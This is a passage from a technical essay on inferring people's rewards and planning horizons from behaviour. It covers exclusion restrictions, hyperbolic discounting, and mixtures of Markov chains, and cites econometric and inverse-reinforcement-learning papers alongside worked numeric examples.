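Arcidiacono and Miller also consider variables that affect where actions lead but not how people feel about the actions. In the third row of the table, the record includes some people in Daniel's position who get the full benefit of work and others who get half. The first group works 88% of the time and the second 62%, so their log-odds of working are 2 and 0.5. The difference of 1.5 is half the later benefit, so the full benefit is 3 and the immediate reward is −1. This method works even with windows of a single evening, but the observer must know that the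 two groups dislike the work equally and value the benefit equally, and that work is exactly half as useful to the second group. Observing the same person in a second environment relies on a similar comparison.

### Watching until the end

If the observer can follow the agent until there is nothing left to plan for, the last decision reveals the immediate rewards. On his last evening, Daniel works 27% of the time, which shows that his immediate reward for working is 1 lower than for not working. If that is also true on earlier evenings, when he works 88% of the time, working on those evenings must bring a future benefit of 3. The observer can continue backwards through the whole plan in this way.

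Kim and colleagues prove when this kind of reasoning works for agents who make softmax choices in a deterministic environment. There, an observer can calculate the differences in total reward between complete trajectories from the same starting point by comparing how often the agent takes each one. The observer then has to work out the reward of each step from the totals by solving a system of linear equations, much like working out the price of each item in a shop from many customers' bills. The system has a single solution only if the trajectories are varied enough.

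Suppose a person has to alternate between two places, A and B. Without discounting, we could add 1 to the reward at A and subtract 1 from the reward at B without changing how trajectories of the same length from the same start compare. Kim and colleagues show that, when the person can get from any situation to any other, a long enough horizon determines the reward function up to a constant unless some number greater than one divides the length of every possible loop, as two does here. An option to stay put rules this out because it creates a loop of length one. They therefore suggest that a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values should build a maze in which the mouse can remain where it is.

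Randomness in the environment makes the problem harder. Kim and colleagues give an example in which every action leads to a completely random next state. One state could be worth 10 more than each of the others, but no action makes the agent more likely to reach it, so the agent behaves as it would if all states were equally good.

Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with chance. They require that:

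- the reward function stays the same over time, and the observer knows the discount factor and the transition function
- the observer knows the agent's policy at every step up to the horizon
- the agent can reach every state by the last decision, and its actions differ enough in where they lead
- the observer knows the terminal reward, which is what each final state is worth once the last decision is over

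Under these conditions, the behaviour determines the reward function up to a constant. If outcomes are certain and the agent can stay in its starting state, a horizon one step longer than it takes to reach the farthest state is enough. For a student who has learned no chapters and can learn one each evening, up to ten, that is eleven evenings. In a three-state example where the agent can't stay put, the paper's construction uses seven steps.

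Short windows fail the last condition. When a window ends in the middle of a plan, the terminal reward is the continuation value at that point, which is the unknown that caused the problem. Even a record that runs up to the exam may not be enough. If the benefit of studying arrives after the last decision, as a pass does, the observer needs to know in advance how much the student values a pass. Otherwise, the record would have to continue past the exam until the pass offers no further benefits that depend on her choices.

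Identifying the reward also depends heavily on assuming that the reward function is constant. Cao and colleagues and *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both show that if rewards can differ from one evening to the next, one number remains undetermined for every state at every step before the end. Knowing that nothing follows the last evening then reveals only how the student feels about work on that evening. She might have enjoyed it all month and become sick of it on the final day. One advantage of the assumption is that it can be tested, since many patterns of behaviour over time don't fit any constant reward function.

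The data is also hard to collect. A long trajectory may visit the same state many times, but it passes through each date before a deadline only once. The observer therefore needs many complete runs, as Cao and colleagues point out. For a plan lasting months, this means following many people with the same goal from beginning to end.

### Solving for the future

In inverse optimal control, the control engineers' version of the problem, a window from the middle of a single trajectory can be enough to recover the agent's preferences. The problem goes back at least to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function from optimal behaviour. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) treats what happens after the window as a set of unknowns and solves for them along with the preferences.

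The agent controls a system with a continuous state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. It minimises a total cost, a weighted sum of known features such as the square of the force it uses. The observer wants to find the weights. Because the agent is exactly optimal, slightly changing any of its actions would produce no first-order change in the total cost. Each observed action therefore gives the observer an equation involving the weights and the effect that a slight change in the action would have had after the window ends.

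This effect depends on how sensitive the remaining cost is to a small change in each dimension of the state at the end of the window. Engineers call these sensitivities the costate, and together they give the slope of the continuation value at that point. Because the observer considers only small changes to one optimal path, the observer needs only this slope, not the continuation value of every state. This leaves far fewer unknowns than one for every state.

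Jin and colleagues collect the equations in what they call the recovery matrix:

recovery matrix × (weights, costate) = 0

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so the observer can only hope to learn their proportions. For this, the number of independent equations, called the rank of the matrix, has to equal the number of unknowns minus one. Each step provides as many equations as there are control dimensions, which are the quantities the agent can adjust. The window must therefore have a length of at least

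⌈(number of features + number of state dimensions − 1) / number of control dimensions⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This length is enough only if every equation adds something new. The observer can calculate the rank from the data and see whether it is high enough, which makes this one of the few methods that can warn its user that a window is too short.

In one simulation, the agent controlled a system with two state dimensions and one control dimension for 100 steps. There were three features, so the minimum window length was four steps. The true weights were 0.507 and 0.845 on the squares of the two state variables and 0.169 on the square of the control, a ratio of 3 to 5 to 1. Jin and colleagues compared their method with earlier ones that used the same optimality conditions but left out the effects after the window.

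When observation began at step 1, the earlier methods needed about 25 steps to find the right weights, and when it began at step 3 they needed about 60. When it began at step 6, 54 or 84, they settled on weights of 0.018, −0.382 and 0.924 and stayed there until the window reached the end of the trajectory. These weights were far from right. They made the control seem to matter most to the agent, when it mattered least, and the negative weight implied that the agent wanted the second state variable to be far from zero, when it was trying to bring it close. An observer who saw the estimate settle as more data came in might well have taken that as a sign that it was correct.

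With the future included as an unknown, the estimates reached the true weights after about 20 steps wherever the window began, which is still five times the minimum. The agent brought the system close to rest within about ten steps, and after that its actions hardly varied, so each new observation added little. New observations of a person who has settled into a routine would probably add little too.

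Noise makes the gap larger. Jin and colleagues also simulated a robot arm with four state dimensions, two control dimensions and two features, for which the formula gives a minimum of three steps. Their method needed an average of 65 of the 2,000 steps at the lowest noise level they tried, 101 at the middle level and 289 at the highest. Adding four irrelevant candidate features at the middle level raised the average to 414. With these longer windows, the recovered weights were accurate to within about 0.3% on average.

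If twenty quantities described everything relevant about a person's situation, ten features covered everything they might care about, and they adjusted one thing each day, a month of observation would exceed the formula's minimum of 29 days. But the method assumes that the observer knows exactly how actions change the state, that the feature list is complete, and that the agent behaves optimally apart from small errors. People also often choose between separate options, such as whether to enrol on a course. Like the flawless student's evenings, such a choice gives the observer only an inequality instead of an equation.

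## When the agent's planning horizon is unknown

Most of the results so far assume that the observer knows the agent's discount factor. When the agent is a person, the observer usually has to guess it, and the guess affects what the person's choices seem to reveal about their values. Someone who works hard for a distant goal may be patient and care about it moderately, or impatient and care about it very much.

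### Patience or a bigger reward

Suppose a person has one chance to pay a cost of 1 now for a reward that arrives ten steps later, and she takes it. If she chose well, the reward must be worth more than 1 to her after discounting, so γ¹⁰ × reward > 1. What this implies about the reward depends on γ:

| Discount factor | Worth left after ten steps | The reward must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 1.11 |
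| 0.9 | 35% | 2.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1,024 |

More data of the same kind would replace the inequality with an equation, but it wouldn't determine the discount factor. If people in her position make softmax choices with β = 1 and incur the cost 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and the discounted reward must be 3. The undiscounted reward could then be 3.3, 8.6 or 3,072, depending on which row of the table is right.

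An observer can work out the discount factor by seeing how choices change as the reward gets closer, as long as the cost and the reward stay the same. If the same reward were only five steps away, people with a discount factor of 0.99 would pay 90% of the time, those with 0.9 would pay 98% of the time, and those with 0.5 would almost always pay.

A short window shows very little of this change. When the reward moves from ten steps away to nine, people with a discount factor of 0.99 go from paying 88.1% of the time to 88.4%. An observer would need tens of thousands of choices at each distance to be confident of a difference. Comparing windows from people at very different distances from the reward would show a larger difference, but only if those people value the reward equally.

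### When choices identify the discount factor

John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't identify the discount factor, even when the observer knows the complete policy. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived exactly how much short panels leave undetermined. Abbring and Daljord (2018) restate the result in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. If the observer sets the reward for one action, such as rest, to zero in every state, then for any choice probabilities and any discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function fits the data. The observer can therefore determine the other rewards if the discount factor is known, but otherwise every discount factor has its own reward function that fits perfectly. For this reason, economists usually pick a plausible value, such as 0.95.

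Identifying the discount factor requires an assumption about rewards. In the course that students can leave for good at the start of any month, leaving is worth 0. Suppose half of the remaining students stay for the last month, and nothing follows it. That month's classes must then also be worth 0, and being on the course at the start of the month is worth −log 0.5, or 0.69. If 66% of students stay the month before, the log-odds of staying are 0.66. An observer who assumes that classes are worth the same in both months can attribute the whole 0.66 to the future, which gives a discount factor of 0.66/0.69, or about 0.96. Without that assumption, the students could also be ignoring the future completely and valuing the earlier month's classes at 0.66.

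Abbring and Daljord study a more general version of this assumption, called an exclusion restriction. The observer needs two situations in which an action brings the same immediate reward but leads to different futures. If people choose differently in the two situations, the difference must come from how much they care about the future.

One of Abbring and Daljord's examples is American drug insurance. People paid 25% of their drug costs once their spending for the year had reached $275, and 100% once it had reached $2,510. Someone who has spent $1,000 pays the same for a prescription as someone who has spent $2,400, but the second person will soon pay full price. If people close to the threshold late in the year buy less, they must be looking ahead. Another example is a loyalty scheme at petrol stations, where customers bought more often as they got closer to a reward. If the points don't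 change how much a customer enjoys a full tank, the increase is evidence of how much the customer discounts the reward.

Abbring and Daljord proved that one such comparison generally leaves a list of possible discount factors, although economists had often assumed it was enough to identify the right one. The list is finite if the observer can rule out values very close to 1. In an example with three states and two actions, people choose an action 50% of the time in one state and 49% in another, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit exactly. This can happen because the discount factor affects both how different the two futures are and how much a person cares about that difference. The same choices can come from caring little about a large difference or a lot about a small one. In the ten-step example, a discount factor of 0.95 would imply a reward above 1.67, and one of 0.34 would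 imply a reward above 48,000.

The list is shorter when the effects of a choice wear off quickly. If they disappear after one step of choosing the reference action, as when a bus company replaces an engine, there is at most one candidate, and if they take five steps there are at most five. If the effects don't wear off in this way and the problem has a fixed end date, the record generally has to include the end. Magnac and Thesmar had found a different condition that always leaves at most one candidate. But it concerns the difference in value between two artificial sequences of choices, and Abbring and Daljord argue that researchers can rarely tell whether it holds.

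Exclusion restrictions are easiest to defend when the observer knows the future conditions, as with a published price schedule. When the agent's plan is private, the observer would need something that changes the work's later payoff without changing how it feels to do, such as an announcement that an exam will count for twice as much.

Borrowing a discount factor from another setting is risky. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, cite an estimate of 0.41 a week from households' purchases of margarine. With that discount factor, someone considering a university degree would give almost no weight to anything a year away. People who enrol evidently discount the future much less steeply.

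### Assuming the wrong discount factor

In a 2023 paper on misspecification, Skalse and Abate considered an observer who assumes one discount factor when the agent uses another. They proved that, for a broad class of models including softmax choice, the observer is not guaranteed to find a reward function with the right optimal policy. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

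The reason is that the function Φ, which the policy doesn't determine, appears in the reward function alongside the discount factor. Suppose we give a student 10 extra reward for each evening she begins knowing the whole book, and subtract 9.5 from the reward for any action that leads to such an evening. If her discount factor is 0.95, the changes cancel, because −9.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 0. At 0.99 they add up to a gain of 0.4, and at 0.5 to a loss of 4.5.

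Two students with a discount factor of 0.95 behave identically even if only one of them has these changes to her reward function. An observer who wrongly assumes 0.99 will therefore draw the same conclusion about both. But the two reward functions can have different optimal behaviour at 0.99, so the observer's conclusion must be wrong about at least one student.

A wrong value of β, which measures how reliably the agent picks the better option, does much less harm than a wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who gets β wrong will still rank all policies correctly. Their results don't measure the size of the error from a wrong discount factor, because they only classify reward functions as equivalent or not. If the true discount factor is 0.95, guesses of 0.951 and 0.5 both fail their test.

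### Alice and hyperbolic discounting

Psychologists have found that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better than a constant discount factor does. In this model, a reward t steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. The weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly, so people can change their minds just because time has passed.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates this with a gym membership. Buying the membership gives a reward of −1, exercising at the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later gives 30. With k = 1, the plan's value at the start is −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, the value of exercising is −16 + 30/2 = −1, and she would rather go home.

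What she does depends on how she handles this conflict. If she sticks to her original plan, she buys the membership and exercises. If she doesn't anticipate her change of mind, she buys the membership and goes home. If she does anticipate it, she never buys the membership. The reward function and the discounting are the same in all three cases, so an observer has to know how she handles the conflict as well as how she discounts.

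A similar problem arises with Alice, the procrastinator in Steinhardt and Evans's experiment. Writing her paper carries a penalty of 1 and later brings her a reward. Each day of delay carries a tiny penalty, and after the ninth day she can no longer get the reward. The observer knows both penalties and has to infer the reward.

A rational agent would write the paper on the first day or not at all, because if the paper is worth writing, waiting only delays the benefit. A hyperbolic discounter may keep putting it off. Suppose Alice discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the reward is 2.5 and arrives the day after she works, and the penalty is small enough to ignore. To her, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she waits. The next day she makes the same comparison and waits again. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, and 0.25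 is better than nothing, so she writes the paper.

This is why the two versions of Bayesian IRL gave different results for her. After she had waited six days, the rational model, which allowed only for softmax noise, assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. The hyperbolic model, which also allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength, never did, because under that model she might wait even if she cared.

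When Alice finished on the last day, the rational model's estimate of the reward returned to roughly its value before the first day. A reliable agent would have written the paper right away if she cared about it and not at all if she didn't, so the only explanation left was that Alice's choices were very noisy. If she had tossed a coin every day, the sequence would have had a probability of 1 in 512 however much the paper was worth to her, so it would have been no evidence about the reward.

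The hyperbolic model can explain both the delay and the finish without much noise. In the example with k = 1, Alice would have worked on the first day if the reward had been above 3 and never worked if it had been below 2. An observer who knew how she discounted could conclude that the reward was between 2 and 3, whereas one using the rational model would learn almost nothing from the same nine days. Steinhardt and Evans noted that the gap between the two models would be larger if Alice had more days to finish.

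### What hyperbolic discounting leaves open

Allowing for hyperbolic discounting protected the observer from a confident mistake about Alice, but it adds unknowns. Even if the observer knows exactly how a person discounts and has unlimited data, the observed choices leave one number per state undetermined, as they do under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove this for softmax versions of people who anticipate their changes of mind and people who don't, in environments where every sequence of choices eventually ends.

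This ambiguity matters if a machine is supposed to help people carry out their plans. The machine might try to work out what Alice would do if she discounted exponentially and could stick to her decisions. Skalse and Abate show that, for any reward function she might have, another produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This is true in nearly all environments unless the exponential discount factor equals the weight she gives to a reward one step away. However, the theorem doesn't restrict which reward functions are possible. In Alice's case, the observer already knew how much doing the work reduced her reward, and such knowledge can remove much of the ambiguity.

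Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov study a simpler model of present bias that economists often use. It has an ordinary discount factor and an additional factor that reduces the weight of everything in the future by the same proportion. If the additional factor is 0.8 and the ordinary one is 0.5, a reward one step away has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and one two steps away has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.2. The people in the model know they will be biased again tomorrow.

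An observer using exclusion restrictions can learn only the product of the two factors from two periods of choices. Separating them requires a third period, and even then the separation is fragile. Abbring and colleagues simulated three periods of choices with these two values. Their method recovered both values from the exact choice probabilities. But when they generated 100 data sets of a million simulated people each, the estimates spread out along the curve on which the two factors multiply to about 0.4. The data therefore determined the product fairly well but the individual factors poorly.

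A model with a single ordinary discount factor gave an estimate of 0.40, which describes well how the simulated people treat tomorrow but is a poor guide to their long-term plans. They would give up 1 now for a reward ten steps away only if that reward exceeded 1,280, whereas the estimate of 0.40 implies a threshold of about 9,500. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for more direct evidence of present bias, such as people choosing to restrict their own future options.

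### People with the same goal and different horizons

Comparing people can help the observer infer their reward function if they share a goal but differ in patience. For example, intensive care doctors may want the same outcome for a patient but differ in how quickly they try to take the patient off a ventilator. Knowing two such experts' policies and discount factors could be enough to identify the reward function up to a constant. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study the case where the observer has to infer the discount factors too.

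In their simplest simulated environment with two experts, some reward function reproduced both experts' behaviour perfectly for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these reward functions led to large errors on new tasks. With three experts, only the true discount factors fitted among those on a grid with steps of 0.01, in this environment and two others. The third expert adds a discount factor and a set of continuation values to infer, but also a full set of choices that must be consistent with the same reward function. In these environments, the added choices were enough to rule out the other discount factors on the grid.

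I find this encouraging, but it relies heavily on the experts having the same reward function. If one student studies tonight and another doesn't, they may differ in patience or in how much they value a pass. Yao and colleagues' method assumes they value it equally, and they leave the case where both rewards and horizons vary to future work. The observer in these tests also had the experts' exact policies, whereas choice probabilities estimated from real records would all have some error.

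### Why a shorter horizon can work better

An observer who doesn't know the horizon could try several and keep the one that best predicts behaviour. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that this often favours a horizon that is too short.

One study simulated experts with a discount factor of 0.99 in four kinds of grid environment. Two had rewards only at a few goals, and in the other two, rewards depended on nearby objects. The study then ran two standard IRL algorithms with various discount factors and amounts of data, and counted the states in which the learned policy chose a different action from the expert's. For both algorithms and every amount of data, the discount factor that produced the fewest errors was below the expert's 0.99.

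Xu and colleagues explain that a shorter horizon can help by reducing overfitting. With a long horizon, a reward anywhere in the environment can affect what the agent does almost everywhere else. The algorithm can therefore produce many different policies, and a small data set may not be enough to choose the right one. With a short horizon, only nearby rewards matter, so there are fewer policies to choose from. The algorithm can't represent some of what the expert is doing, but it is less likely to be misled by gaps in the data.

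Their theorem splits the possible loss into an error from too little data and an error from planning with the wrong horizon, and it puts an upper limit on each. If the agent's true discount factor is 0.99, assuming 0.9 instead reduces one multiplier in the limit on the data error from 10,000 to 100. But it raises the limit on the horizon error from 0 to 90 times the largest single-step reward, and the agent could earn at most 100 times that reward in total. These limits are too loose to show that 0.9 would be better in any particular case, so most of the evidence comes from the experiments.

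The explanation also needs some restriction on the reward function. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of possible policies grows with the discount factor for a restricted class of rewards. If every action in every state could have any reward, Cao and colleagues' result would imply that an agent with no foresight could produce any softmax policy, so shortening the horizon would not rule out any of these policies.

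The experts all planned with a discount factor of 0.99, so these results don't mean that they were short-sighted. The best assumed value changed with the amount of data even though the experts stayed the same. Xu and colleagues chose this value by cross-validation. They fitted the rewards to 80% of the observations, tested how well the resulting policies predicted the other 20%, and kept the discount factor that did best. This worked almost as well as choosing with access to the expert's full policy. But the discount factor that best predicts a person's actions depends on more than their patience.

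The learned reward function may also compensate for a planning horizon that is too short. If a student studies for an exam ten days away and the algorithm looks only two days ahead, it can still predict that she will study in the evenings by rewarding studying itself. This would work for imitating her this week, but a machine that acted on this reward function might keep her studying after the exam had been cancelled. Xu and colleagues tested whether the learned policies matched the expert in the same environment, so their experiments wouldn't detect this mistake.

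They measured the amount of data relative to the number of states. By that measure, even a billion short recordings of human behaviour may be a small data set, since people can be in far more than a billion different situations. An observer who chose the planning horizon that best predicted those recordings could easily settle on a short one, even if the people recorded were planning far ahead.

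## Many people seen briefly and one person followed for long

A record of one student for a thousand evenings contains as many choices as a record of a thousand students for one evening each. The two may also have similar coverage. If exams come twice a year, each record will include five or six evenings just before an exam. But the observer of the single student also knows that all the choices belong to the same person. By the shuffling argument, this knowledge adds nothing if everyone has the same reward function and the recorded state is complete. When either condition fails, knowing which choices belong together can be more informative than a huge number of extra choices.

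### Panels and cross-sections

In economics, panel data follow the same individuals over time. A repeated cross-section observes different individuals each time, as most opinion polls do. Steinhardt and Evans gave the example of polls that show Hillary Clinton's support rising by two points after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters switched from Donald Trump to her, or 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. If the pollsters asked different people before and after the speech, their results fit both explanations.

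Two polls of different people can fit many patterns of switching. If support for Trump's opponent rose from 48% to 50% and everyone else backed Trump, anywhere from 2% to 50% of voters could have switched to her. Larger polls would measure the two-point rise more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range. A pollster who asked the same thousand people twice could count the switchers.

The same difficulty arises in telling different plans from different stages of one plan. Consider three large classes of students who make softmax choices with β = 1:

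- In the indifferent class, nobody minds whether they work or rest.
- In the divided class, half the students like work by 2 and the other half dislike it by 2. Nobody is working towards anything.
- In the exam class, everyone dislikes work by 2 and has an exam every six months, with the dates spread evenly over the year. In the three months before an exam, each evening of work brings a later benefit of 4. In the three months after it, work brings nothing.

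| Class | Share working on a given evening | Share working on both of two evenings in a row | Share working on both of two evenings three months apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Divided | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| Exam | 50% | 39% | 10% |

Without the exam dates, a record of single evenings looks the same for all three classes, however many students it covers. An observer who fitted one reward function to it would conclude that students are indifferent, which is right about one class but wrong about every student in the other two. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a related result about comparisons in which people choose between two options and nobody records who chose what. These comparisons establish which option people favour overall, but no number of them establishes what the disagreement consists of. A 50–50 split could come from people who are each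 undecided or from two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences.

Linking two consecutive evenings lets the observer distinguish the indifferent class from the divided one, and a hundred students would probably be enough. It hardly helps distinguish the exam class from the divided one, because two consecutive evenings nearly always fall in the same stage of the plan. The observer would need tens of thousands of students to notice that difference, but only a few dozen if the two evenings were three months apart.

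Returning to the same people later can be more useful than watching them continuously for a week, because nobody has to record the evenings in between. But to choose a good interval, the observer needs some idea of how long the plan takes. After six months, each person in the exam class would be back at the stage where they were first observed, and the class would look divided again.

### How many linked steps are needed

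The observer of these classes had only three explanations to choose from. Usually the observer has to work out from the data what groups there are and how each behaves, and two linked evenings are too few for this. Suppose that in another class, 60% work on 81% of evenings and the other 40% work on 3%. This class matches the divided class on single evenings and on pairs of evenings. The two classes differ only over three evenings. In the divided class 34% work on all three, compared with 32% in the new class. To describe two such groups, the observer has to find three unknowns: how often each group works and how large one of them is. Two linked evenings supply only two numbers, so three evenings are needed to get the third.

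Behaviour usually also depends on circumstances, which adds more unknowns. A common model is a mixture of Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a mixture, each person belongs to one of several groups, each with its own chain, and the observer doesn't know who belongs to which group. *On Mixtures of Markov Chains* (Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2016) gives the example of a maps app. Some people open it to get directions and others to find a nearby business, but the app's owner sees only their swipes and taps.

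Gupta and colleagues proved that runs of just three states can be enough to recover every group's chain. If everyone belonged to one group, the first state would not help predict the third once the middle state was known, so any such help is evidence of several groups. For each middle state, the observer tabulates how often each first state occurs with each last state. Each table is the sum of simpler tables, one per group, but a single table can be split in many ways. The tables constrain each other because the chance that a member of a group starts in state A and moves to state B affects both the table with A in the middle and the table with B in the middle. Only one way of splitting them is consistent across all the tables, apart from the order of the groups.

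The proof assumes that the observer knows the number of groups and the exact probability of every three-state run. Every group must sometimes start in every state, and there must be at least twice as many states as groups. A record that distinguishes only work from rest has two states, which is too few for even two groups. Three evenings were still enough for the divided class because yesterday's choice had no effect on today's. According to *Markovletics* (2024), the groups must also behave differently in every state if the runs are this short. People with different long-term goals may not meet this condition, since they could behave alike on most days.

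The chains also have to satisfy a technical condition, which Gupta and colleagues showed holds for almost all mixtures. However, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2023), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains with Quality Guarantees*, point out that the method fails if a group's states fall into separate parts that can't be reached from each other. Such chains are a negligible fraction of all possible chains, but they are common in practice, for example when a website has two sections with no link between them. In one of their simulations, the original method blended two groups into two others that didn't exist. Their own method handles many of these cases. It also estimates the number of groups by checking how many simpler tables the data require, but it tends to count groups that behave almost identically as one.

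Econometricians have asked the same question about panels of people's choices. Kasahara and Shimotsu (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, showed that three periods are enough in a simple case, where people's circumstances change in the same way whichever group they belong to. Circumstances must also take at least as many values as there are groups, and the groups must respond to them differently enough. If past choices directly affect present ones, the result requires at least six periods, and the rules by which people choose must stay the same over time.

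Higgins and Jochmans (2023) found a gap in the six-period argument, which economists often cite, in *Identification of Mixtures of Dynamic Discrete Choices*. The argument recovers the groups' behaviour in each state but doesn't match the groups across states. Suppose a class contains two groups of students. After an evening of work, one group works again 90% of the time and the other 40%. After an evening of rest, one group works 60% of the time and the other 10%. The class might consist of keen students (90% and 60%) and reluctant ones (40% and 10%). Or the 90% and the 10% might belong to the same students, who tend to repeat what they did the evening before.

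Higgins and Jochmans solved this by using paths between states. Each person stays in the same group along a path, so paths can be used to match a group's behaviour in one state with its behaviour in another. The method needs four consecutive observations per person, or three "effective" ones, since the first is only a starting point. There must be at least as many states as groups, at least one state must be connected to every other by paths that all groups sometimes take, and the groups must behave differently enough. With six observations, the number of groups could be as high as the square of the number of states. In a simulation with two very different groups, two states and 500 people observed four times each, estimates of one group's share, which was actually 40%, had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

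All these results assume that behaviour depends only on the recorded state or on a short stretch of the past. Under Higgins and Jochmans's general rule, if behaviour depends on the last p observations, the observer needs 3 + p in a row. If tonight's choice depends on the last 30 evenings, the observer needs 33 consecutive evenings. The main obstacle is the number of possible 30-evening histories. Each would count as a separate situation, and, as with Christiano's lookup table, there would be far too many to observe.

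The assumption fails when people follow a plan and the record doesn't show which stage they have reached. If the data covered four consecutive evenings for each member of the exam class, a method that looks for memoryless groups would report one group that likes work and another that dislikes it. This result would fit the data almost perfectly but be wrong, because every student has the same values and will behave like a member of the other group in a few months.

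### How much data this takes

In *Dynamical mixture modeling with fast, automatic determination of Markov chains*, Miles and Webber (2024) write that methods based on three-state runs need 100 million of them to bring the classification error below 10%. They cite Gupta and colleagues, whose paper doesn't report this. In that paper, 100 million is the number of simulated runs in an experiment that varied the number of states from 6 to 30 and the number of groups from 3 to 9. The experiment measured error as the average distance between the true and estimated transition probabilities, not as the share of runs assigned to the wrong group.

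The figure still gives a reasonable idea of how much data it takes to learn what the groups are like. In Spaeh and Tsourakakis's simulations with 20 states and three groups, 100 million runs worked about as well as knowing the exact probabilities, while a million gave noticeably worse results. The amount needed grows quickly with the number of states. With 1,000 states there are a billion possible three-state runs, so a billion recordings would include each one only once on average.

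Observing more people doesn't solve the problem of working out which group a particular person belongs to. Even an observer who knows everything about the two halves of the divided class will guess wrong about 12% of the time after watching someone for one evening, 4% after three evenings and 0.5% after seven. If the two halves worked on 55% and 45% of evenings instead, the observer would still be wrong 39% of the time after seven evenings, and would need about 160 evenings to get the error down to 10%.

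Miles and Webber proved a general limit of this kind, which depends on how differently the groups behave and on the length of the run, but not on the number of runs. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that doubling the length squares the error, so one mistake in ten becomes one in a hundred. The error fell more slowly in their test on real data. They took the listening histories of the ten heaviest users of the music service Last.fm in 2007, cut them into segments, and tried to work out which segments came from the same person. The error was 45% with segments of 100 steps and 30% with 250, where the rule of thumb would give about 14%. Most of the mistakes involved four people with similar tastes.

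Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, first pooled all the runs to find the main ways in which they differed, then grouped the most similar ones. This method sorted simulated runs into two groups with an average accuracy of 96.6%, compared with 73.2% for the usual method, which starts from a random guess about the groups and repeatedly improves it. There were only 1,000 runs, but they had to be fairly long, because accuracy improved sharply only once they reached 60 to 70 steps.

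Both figures are correct, but the experiment didn't test whether the method can tell people apart by their choices. Both groups of simulated agents followed the same policy as they moved around a grid, but in one group the environment tended to push the agent towards worse squares. The method's guarantees rely on such differences in the environment. Kausik and colleagues describe an optional measure that compares how often each action occurs in each state, but they left it out of the experiment's sorting step and don't prove that it works.

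Each run also has to be longer than the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting point to stop mattering. The mixing time in the experiment was about 25 steps. A student's position in a six-month plan matters for months, so by this measure the runs would probably have to be longer than the plan. Researchers don't yet know the exact minimum run length. *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025) proves a lower limit on the error and gives a method that comes close to it, but the method requires longer runs than have been proven necessary.

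### Why groups of behaviour aren't groups of values

Even with enough data to recover every group's chain exactly, the observer learns only how people move between states, which depends on both what they choose and what happens as a result. A group that rarely finishes a chapter may study rarely or learn slowly. The observer can separate these explanations and obtain each group's policy by including the action in the state, as Higgins and Jochmans do in one of their examples.

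Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that each policy still leaves one free number for every state, so three groups and 1,000 states leave 3,000 free numbers. The method also would not separate Clara, who enjoys her work, from Daniel, who works for a later benefit, as long as both work on 88% of evenings. Gupta and colleagues note that when two groups have identical chains, runs of any length are compatible with any division of people between the groups. People with the same reward function can also end up in different groups if they differ in patience or in what they know.

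Separating the groups is still worthwhile, because mixing them can distort the results of methods that do recover rewards. In the earlier example of a course that students can leave for good, staying rates of 88% in March and 95% in April implied that a month of classes was worth −1, if all the students were alike. But suppose that 19% of the students each have a 37% chance of staying each month and the others almost never leave. The staying rate would still rise from 88% to 95%, because most of the students likely to leave would be gone by April. Classes would then be worth about −1 to the students who tend to leave and about 0 to the rest, so the original calculation would be wrong for about four-fifths of the students.

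### Pooling what people have in common

An observer can also let everyone have different values, rather than sorting people into groups, and assume that something else is shared. The best-developed methods use pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two items and picks one. In *Preference Completion* (2015), each person has a score for every item, and all the scores come from a small number r of underlying patterns of taste. For films, the patterns might be a liking for violence, for jokes and for old films. People differ only in how much weight they give to each pattern.

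Under this assumption, the number of comparisons needed per person is about

r × (1 + number of items / number of people)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With five patterns, 1,000 items and 10,000 people, this comes to 5.5. The logarithmic factors are not negligible, and the number that the paper proves sufficient is closer to 500. That is still far below the tens of thousands it gives for someone modelled in isolation.

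Adding more people reduces only the second term in the brackets, so the requirement never falls below about r comparisons per person. Other people's choices can show what the items are like, but not how much weight she gives to each pattern, which can be learned only from her own choices. Real data sets may have fewer comparisons than this. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) gives the example of LM Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. Its January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

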